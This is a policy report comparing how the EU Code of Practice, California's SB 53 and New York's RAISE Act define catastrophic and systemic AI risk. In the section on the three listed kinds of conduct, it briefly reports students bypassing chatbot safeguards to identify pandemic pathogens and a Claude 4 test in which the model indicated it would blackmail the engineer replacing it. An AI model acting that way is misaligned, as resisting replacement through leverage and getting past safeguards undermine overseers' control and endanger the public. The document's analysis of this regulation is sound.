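# Listed harm pathways and severity definitions in AI law: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

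## What the three texts are and why their definitions matter

The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main texts that set out which dangers a developer of advanced AI must examine before it releases a model. Each text defines the risks it covers and does not require a developer to examine dangers outside that definition.

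Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital network. The model lists which systems to hit and in what order. People make every decision and launch the attack themselves, and 80 patients die. Who had to consider this use before the model came out depends on a few words in each definition, and the number of deaths alone does not settle it.

In this report, a *harm pathway* is the sequence of steps by which a model leads to serious harm. In the hospital case, the model helps plan an attack, the attack stops equipment from working, and people die. A law can cover only one of two pathways that end in the same number of deaths. The *assessor* is whoever has to examine a given pathway, inside or outside the developer. Checking that a developer followed its own procedures is a different job, because a developer could follow them exactly, and satisfy an auditor, without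 ever having thought about hospitals.

Drafters can specify which harm pathways a law covers in several ways. A *closed list* covers only the pathways it names. A *severity threshold* sets the minimum harm that a risk must involve for the law to apply, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A *residual clause* at the end of a list extends it to unlisted harms of comparable gravity, in words such as "or any other harm of similar severity".

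The European and American texts both combine a list of harms with a severity test, so the usual contrast between a European list and an American severity test describes neither accurately. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must assess four *specified systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further risks, which count if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

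The two state laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of model conduct, which concern CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and escape from control. Both laws limit the definition to these three kinds, whereas the EU Code of Practice has an open-ended list and a severity test with no numerical threshold.

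### How a definition sets the work

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 determines the scope of several duties the Act places on large developers. The Act's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the Act defines as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, and its use of third parties to assess the same risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models,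 every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The statute does not require a developer to set a threshold for a danger outside the definition, test for it or summarise the results. The developer may still test for it, and may have good commercial reasons to.

The duty to report incidents is slightly broader than the duty to assess risks. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but it also includes a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that results in the death or injury of even one person. A California developer may therefore have to report a single death within 15 days even though it never had to assess the risk of a single death.

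The corresponding term in the Code is "systemic risk", and more obligations depend on it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to write scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, run state-of-the-art evaluations, model how the harm might come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it is.

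For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must also define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks it identifies itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory must cover both kinds of risk in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model reaches the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and files an interim report.

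The Code's duty to report incidents does not depend on its list of harm pathways. If a model's involvement leads to a death, directly or indirectly, the signatory must file an initial report within 10 days of learning of that involvement, except in exceptional circumstances. For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. A signatory would therefore have something to report after the hospital attack either way, but the definition does affect whether it had to consider such an attack beforehand.

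### The EU Code and the duty behind it

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company that follows the Code's safety chapter can use this as evidence that it meets Article 55. A company that doesn't must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but Article 55 still applies to any of its models that qualify.

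The Code's list of four specified risks binds only signatories. A non-signatory faces only the Act's general definition of systemic risk, which names broad areas such as public health, public security and fundamental rights but no particular harm pathway. The Commission would presumably compare a non-signatory's methods with the Code, but the company could dispute which risks it had to examine in a way that a signatory could not.

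Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine their providers from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, but the main delay it proposed was for "high-risk" AI systems such as recruitment tools, which are a separate category with their own duties.

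It is uncertain how many companies Article 55 covers. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

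The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as computing power. Their concern matters for the definition because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at the frontier. A company whose model passed the threshold but lagged well behind the leaders could therefore have to carry out an elaborate search for risks that, by definition, its model hardly poses. The Code has no revenue threshold, although small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports.

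### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, it is the only state frontier AI law in force.

It has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The others must publish a basic transparency report (with details such as release date, languages and intended uses), report incidents, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

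Because of the revenue test, a start-up with several billion dollars of investors' money and few customers could train a frontier model and have no duty under SB 53 to assess what the model might do. The legislature seems to have expected its thresholds to become outdated, since it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and of both kinds of developer.

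New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accounts of the Act that rely on the June 2025 bill are out of date, because that version used a different term, *critical harm*, with a different definition. The amended wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The amended wording takes effect on 1 January 2027.

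The amended RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and differs from California's law mainly in its reporting and enforcement rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can issue regulations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

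Illinois has followed with SB 315, which the legislature sent to the governor on 26 June 2026. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, counted it among three enacted state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or undergo annual independent audits until 1 January 2028. Only Illinois requires these audits.

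Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. Companies can write one framework for all three states. But the states have also copied any gap in the definition, so a developer with no duty to assess a pathway in California has none in the other two either.

### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. The federal government has spent a year trying to use pre-emption against state AI laws without passing a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a trade-press report of 29 November, traces these attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state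 AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a framework with recommendations for legislation. In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to do this. Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the question and while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. California's and New York's definitions therefore stand, at least until a court or Congress acts.

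Congress is the more serious threat to them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They then introduced a bill, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

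The bill would replace the state definition with a slightly different federal one. Both combine the severity threshold with three kinds of conduct, but the states list help with a CBRN weapon, while the July summary lists help with "a CBRN or cyber weapon". The bill also classifies developers partly by their AI spending. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large, which would close much of the gap for well-funded start-ups.

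By November the sponsors were moving towards a softer form of pre-emption. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's summary of 19 November calls for a federal floor, under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive and weaker ones would be pre-empted. It is still unsettled who would decide which law is more protective, and that would be hard to decide when one law has the wider definition and the other the stricter audit. A new House with a Democratic majority takes over the debate in January 2027.

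## The case for a severity threshold with a closed list

California and New York define catastrophic risk with five conditions and three exclusions. A developer has to assess a danger only if it meets all five conditions and no exclusion applies. Supporters of the two laws argue that this narrowness is a merit, and their case depends on exactly what the wording covers.

### The five conditions

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but neither statute defines these words. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. An accident that nobody could have predicted falls outside the definition, as does a familiar danger with a negligible chance of happening.

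The developer's handling of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the main cause. Storage and internal use count as well as release, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk before its release, for instance if thieves could copy it from the company's servers and use it to make a weapon.

To pass the severity threshold, the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be "tangible or intangible" in AGORA's copy of SB 53, which suggests that stolen funds count. It is less clear whether wages and sales lost during a long power cut count, because they are economic losses but not obviously damage to anyone's property.

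A separate section of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes a fall in the value of equity (ownership stakes such as shares) from property damage. California adopted the same rule first. Without it, the billion-dollar test would be easy to meet, since a company worth $100 billion loses $1 billion in market value whenever its shares fall by 1%.

The harm must also come from a "single incident", another phrase that neither law defines. On the natural reading, a hundred accidents that each kill one person do not amount to a catastrophic risk, even if the same flaw in one model causes all of them.

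Lastly, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Helping a human wrongdoer counts only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Cyberattacks and the four crimes count only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. The hospital attack described earlier falls outside the definition because people launched it, even though the model planned it.

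The test for crimes is hypothetical because the law does not treat a model as a criminal. A developer has to work out which crime a person would have committed by doing what the model did. Manslaughter is not on the list. If an unsupervised model killed 60 people through what would be ordinary carelessness in a person, the incident would probably not qualify unless the model had also evaded control.

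Evading control is the broadest item. It requires no weapon or crime, and its wording covers any method of escape, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

All five conditions must be met. The casualties or losses must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so the three kinds of conduct narrow the severity threshold and are not alternatives to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank explainer, wrongly lists the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any model that could give expert help with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk, however few people the weapon could hurt, and so would any model likely to contribute to 51 deaths by any route. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, treats the conditions as joint requirements, as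 the grammar requires.

### The three exclusions

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could already find, in "a substantially similar form", somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot rely on a competitor's model giving the same answer. The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs, so it would not apply when a model carries out an attack using a published method. How far it applies when a model gathers scattered public facts into usable instructions depends on what "substantially similar" means, which no court has yet had to decide.

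The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. A developer does not have to assess deaths from a lawful military operation that uses its model, however many people die.

The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The exclusion seems to add little, since material contribution is already a condition, but it may reassure a developer whose model is a minor component of someone else's product.

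The definition also affects employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose a violation of the Act or a serious danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who worries about a harm outside the definition has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### How the wording changed during 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and its definition was still changing three weeks before the bill became law. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), show the change. The first, written for a hearing on 16 July, describes the draft of 8 July. The second, for a hearing on 11 September, describes the text that the governor later signed.

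| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, leaving out lost equity value |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help | Expert-level help |
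| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human supervision |
| Control | Evading the developer or user | Evading the developer or user |
| Exclusions | None in the committee's summary | Three |

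Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but almost every other change narrowed it. According to the September analysis, the narrowing amendments addressed opponents' concerns. The analysis does not explain the lower casualty threshold.

Of these changes, the removal of "or assist in" probably matters most. The July draft would have covered the hospital attack, in which the model assisted, if more than 20 people had been seriously injured in addition to the 80 killed. The 80 deaths alone would pass the threshold in the enacted text, but that text no longer covers assistance. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" matters for fraud. If a model stole small sums from a million people over six months, the thefts would plainly have been a scheme under the earlier wording, but a developer could now argue that each was a separate incident.

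New York adopted SB 53's definition almost unchanged. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Lawmakers did win shorter reporting deadlines and more detailed safety plans. The new definition replaced one that set its threshold at 100 people and also relied on specified kinds of model conduct, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

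### Why these three kinds of conduct

Few supporters defended the closed list itself, and most praised the transparency that the laws would bring. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. The company described catastrophic risks as ones that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", but did not mention the three listed kinds of conduct (Anthropic, 2025).

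The Assembly committee gave a reason for them, starting from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group of academics and other experts published in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding 2024 bill. The report advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other earlier technology already made possible.

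In the committee's view, each listed kind of conduct once required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to articles about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. A frontier model can also write the malicious code for a large cyberattack and find weaknesses to exploit by itself, which once took a skilled computer scientist.

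This argument from marginal risk supports the weapons item well. It also supports covering AI assistance with cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code for a human attacker, which the enacted text leaves out because the September amendments removed it. The committee repeated its July explanation almost word for word even though the draft had changed since then.

The committee also cited experiments. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to explore whether untrained people could create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. In a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, researchers told the model that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model's response indicated that it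 would blackmail the engineer.

These experiments justify worry, but they do not measure marginal risk. The committee mentions no comparison group of students who had only a search engine, which is needed to answer the working group's question. As the committee acknowledged, the blackmail took place in a research setting, and experts disagree considerably about how much risk such behaviour implies.

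The working group's authority therefore supports focusing on what AI adds, but it doesn't support this particular list. The group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, welcomed the signed Act as a move towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Their statement appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, notes that the report endorsed no specific bill.

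### Legal certainty

A company should be able to tell from a law what it has to do. Hochul used this argument against the original RAISE Act, objecting in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The chief executive of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised SB 53 because it "gives companies the clarity they need", according to Wiener's collection of endorsements.

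The argument is strongest where penalties are involved. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Companies therefore need to know which statements count as being about catastrophic risk. A commenter under the forum summary of SB 53 argued that the rule gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. The summary's author replied that the Act also forces companies to publish their assessments. If the commenter is right, an open-ended definition could make companies guarded about more subjects.

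The definition is clearer about which subjects it covers than about matters of degree. A company's lawyer can see that a model's political persuasiveness is not listed. But the statute does not define "expert-level" help, "meaningful" supervision or how serious an injury has to be, so it is much harder to tell when those conditions are met. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, complained about this kind of vagueness in the whistleblower provisions. They asked for a "brightline threshold" and called the test of a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk inherently subjective.

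Still, a developer benefits a good deal from knowing which subjects are on the list. It can then decide which specialists to hire and which tests to build, and those are probably larger commitments than deciding a borderline case.

The case for certainty is weaker under these laws than under one that made companies pay for the harm itself, because less is at stake. Wiener's office stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. The Act penalizes companies for failing to publish a compliant document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Under a wider definition, a developer that overlooked a danger might have published a deficient framework, but the Act would not make it pay damages to the victims.

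### Duties that a developer can test

Before release, developers can measure what a model is able to do, but nobody can measure whether it will contribute to more than 50 deaths. The capability thresholds in an SB 53 framework rest on measurements of what the model can do. Developers can use the three kinds of conduct the law lists to choose their first tests. Evaluators can check how much a model helps with a laboratory protocol, whether it can break into a practice network unaided, or whether it tries to evade its controls. If the law gave only a casualty figure, a developer would first have to decide which of the countless ways a model could contribute to that many deaths to test.

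Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. It feared that without a law, competition would give companies "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". California's legislature said that voluntary reports were inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A common list helps because readers can compare two companies' results only if both have examined the same dangers.

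The weakness of this argument is that it favours dangers for which tests already exist. A law that makes current practice a duty usefully stops companies from doing less, but it gives them little reason to develop tests for other dangers.

### Concentrating on the gravest harms

The committee wrote in July that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". Newsom and Wiener presented the final Act as a balance between public safety and a thriving industry. Specialist evaluators are scarce, and a developer that had to look for every harm a general-purpose model might cause could spend less effort checking for biological weapons risks.

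Other laws still apply to lesser harms. SB 53 expressly adds its duties to those under existing law, so a person injured by an AI system can still sue on any grounds that were available before. (The Act does override new local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.) But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, whereas the Act is meant to make developers look for dangers beforehand.

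This argument justifies a severity threshold better than it justifies a closed list. If the aim is to concentrate on the gravest harms, it is hard to see why 500 deaths from a cyberattack that people carried out with a model's help should matter less than 51 deaths from one the model carried out alone. Supporters have to return to the arguments about marginal risk or testability to defend the distinction.

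### One definition for several states

Governor Hochul called New York's law "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois joined California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). A single framework can therefore serve a large part of the market.

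The states agree most closely on the definition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", but the main differences are in reporting deadlines, penalties and Illinois's audits.

Consistency is a reason to copy any definition, and three states could just as well have copied an open-ended one. A closed list has some advantage because it leaves less for courts and regulators in each state to interpret differently. But the same vague terms could still come to mean different things in California and New York, particularly since New York's regulator has broad power to make rules, as Cooley notes, and California's has no similar power.

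### The objection that the list will date

A closed list written in 2025 covers the dangers that lawmakers took seriously at the time. AI capabilities have changed a great deal since then, and the definition does not extend to new kinds of conduct.

Legislators had been warned about some of the dangers that the definition leaves out. Both of the committee's analyses discuss chatbots that persuade people more effectively than humans do, and warn that such manipulation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. They also warn that hospitals and banks could fail together if they all relied on a few models with the same flaw. The definition covers these dangers only where they involve one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

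Supporters reply that the laws are a beginning. AEI's report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said the final version proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Anthropic, though a supporter, wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, and when it called for a national framework, it asked for standards that "can adapt as consensus best practices emerge".

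SB 53 has some of this flexibility. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so its methods should improve as the field does. However, the framework need only cover catastrophic risks as the law defines them. Better practice can change how a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it does not add a fourth kind of conduct to the list.

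Newsom's office also pointed to the Department of Technology's annual review, which it described as recommending "appropriate updates to the law". But that review covers only which models and developers the Act applies to. The July draft would have let the attorney general revise a definition by regulation, but only the definition of a large developer. In every version the committee described, adding to the list of dangers required a new Act of the legislature.

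## The case for a short list with a duty to identify further risks

The EU Code, unlike the state laws, imposes duties for an unlisted risk once a signatory identifies it as systemic. The Code's coverage of unlisted risks therefore depends heavily on how signatories search for them and how easily they can reject a candidate.

### How signatories identify risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the procedure in Measure 2.1. As chairs of the drafting, they made four risks compulsory, and a signatory must assess them even if it doubts that its model poses them:

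- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to acquire;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

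The cyber entry covers help for human attackers, so it would include the hospital attack that the state laws leave out, if that attack were large and sophisticated enough.

To find further risks, a signatory compiles a list of candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The candidates come from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits one of these, so Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon". They include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, free expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The appendix also mentions concentration of power and harmful content such as child sexual abuse material. A signatory has to consult these examples, but the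 wording does not clearly require it to list them all.

The signatory must base the list on evidence gathered by suitable methods, such as literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with experts, and must consider what similar models have done. It must also take account of relevant warnings from the AI Office and its scientific panel. Under one of the chapter's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation), signatories should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. A company would therefore struggle to justify leaving out a risk merely because few people yet use models in the way that creates it.

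For the analysis, Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk and expressly allows for others. Fourteen are capabilities, such as controlling physical systems or automating AI research. Ten are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias or unreliability. The other 13 concern access and context, including how many businesses use the model and how closely people supervise it.

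### The filter on further risks

A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it meets all three conditions in the AI Act's definition. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

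The market condition is not purely economic, because under the Act the impact can result from how widely people use the models or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The condition about high-impact capabilities is the hardest to apply, because "specific to" has at least two plausible meanings. It could cover only risks that less advanced models could not pose, or it could also cover risks that become much greater at the frontier. Appendix 1.2 mentions risks that grow with a model's capabilities, but only as a "contributing" characteristic, alongside features such as speed, irreversibility and the potential for chain reactions. These characteristics inform the decision but do not replace the essential conditions.

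A strict reading would probably exclude discrimination in hiring, however many applicants it affected, because older and weaker models can already produce biased assessments of job applicants. The chairs favour a narrow scope. In the statement that accompanied the European Commission's final text, they asked it to issue enforcement priorities making clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

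No signatory has to run the four specified risks through this filter, because the drafters had already decided that they qualify.

### What an identified risk requires

The signatory then applies the scenarios, evaluations and estimates described earlier to each risk, whether the risk was compulsory or came from its own search. An estimate can be as simple as "unlikely" and "high impact", or give a percentage and a sum in euros. After release, the signatory keeps monitoring the model for signs that the risk has become unacceptable.

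Measure 4.1 contains the only formal difference between the two kinds of risk. Signatories must always define measurable capability tiers for specified risks, but they may use other criteria for risks they identified themselves if tiers are unsuitable. When a signatory defines tiers, its safety framework must describe the protections it would need at each one and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Neither requirement applies to risks without tiers.

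Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it judges each identified risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. An identified risk can therefore delay or block a release, which gives the signatory a reason to reject doubtful candidate risks during risk identification. The signatory must describe its search for risks in its report to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions. But Measure 7.3, which lists what the report must include about risk identification, does not expressly require a reason for each rejected candidate.

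### A steelworks accident, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work unsupervised for days, and software companies plan to build it into control systems for steelworks. Water cools the walls of a blast furnace. If the water leaks and molten metal traps it, it can turn to steam and cause an explosion. The model might mistake a real leak for a faulty sensor and keep the furnace running.

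Major accidents are among the Appendix 1.1 examples, so this one is an obvious candidate for the developer's list. The developer reads accident reports and interviews furnace engineers. It also learns that, in a trial at one plant, an earlier model ignored a real alarm until an operator stepped in. If this could have led to a serious incident, it was a "near miss" under the Code, and the developer has to take it into account.

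The next step is to analyze the risk. An explosion happens too fast for anyone to correct the mistake, and the deaths are irreversible. A long shutdown could also halt factories that depend on the steel. The sources of the risk include the model's ability to control physical systems, its unreliability, and the lack of human supervision at the plant.

The developer then applies the filter. One explosion at one plant might not have a significant impact on the EU market, but if 200 plants run on the same model, they share the same flaw, and both the impact and the potential for spread are much easier to show. The developer must also decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could say no, since a weaker model would misread the sensors even more often. An engineer might answer that no plant would let a weaker model run a furnace alone, so the danger arises only once models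 are good enough for people to trust them. The engineer seems to have the better argument, but the text doesn't rule out the developer's answer. If the developer rejects the risk, the Code doesn't require it to analyse this accident any further.

If the developer accepts the risk, it has to write one or more scenarios. One might follow a leak from the first alarm to the explosion, with a single operator watching several furnaces. The developer could then test the model in a simulated control room with a mixture of real and false alarms. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so the testers couldn't rely only on alarms they had planned. The developer would combine the results with the engineers' evidence to estimate how likely an explosion is and how many people it might kill.

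Capability tiers fit this risk badly because they measure what a model can do, and the danger here is that a capable model will sometimes fail. The developer could reasonably decide that tiers are unsuitable and set a maximum rate of missed alarms instead. It would have to justify that rate and add a safety margin, partly because a real steelworks is messier than a simulation.

If the model misses too many alarms, the developer can improve it, withhold it, or change the licence to bar customers from letting it control a furnace without an operator's approval. The developer must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before going ahead. Once the model is on the market, the developer would keep collecting reports from plants.

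A toxic leak from a chemical works might not need to pass the filter, because the CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. Two industrial accidents with the same death toll could therefore be treated differently depending on what escaped.

### From six named risks to four

The Code went through three drafts in five months, and the chairs received hundreds of comments on each of the first two. The list of named risks became shorter, and the rules for risks not on the list changed direction twice.

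| Version | Named risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Others might qualify |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering a further list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | A list for "potential consideration" |
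| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must search five broad types of risk |

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* summarises the six risks in the original list. The AI Office's survey on that draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked participants to name risks to add and to say how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It limited each answer to 500 characters.

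The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination on the compulsory list, but only where it came from a model's own tendencies and not from deliberate misuse. The draft required tiers for every identified risk, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable. It was less clear about the additional risks. One passage committed signatories to "considering" them, while another only invited signatories to draw on them.

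The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out. The optional list also included major accidents, privacy, critical infrastructure and the stability of the financial system. Under the draft, signatories commit to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further work.

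The final text did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it replaced optional consideration of further risks with a duty to identify them. It also added examples that Tech Policy Press does not list among the third draft's optional risks, including public mental health and concentration of power. It no longer names one example from the second draft, the "single points of failures" that arise when many organisations rely on a few models. California's committee was referring to this danger when it warned about hospitals and banks failing together. A signatory could still identify it under risks to critical sectors.

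Dropping the requirement for tiers on every risk probably helps the search for further risks, even though it looks like a concession to companies. Under the second draft, a company that identified a risk it could not measure in tiers would have taken on a duty it could not fulfil.

### The chairs' case

In the second draft, the chairs listed the considerations behind their choice of named risks. The three practical ones were that major international documents should recognise the risk, that a developer should be able to assess it meaningfully at the level of the model, and that existing work should show that some assessment is possible. Making an assessment compulsory for everyone is reasonable only if there is some way to carry it out.

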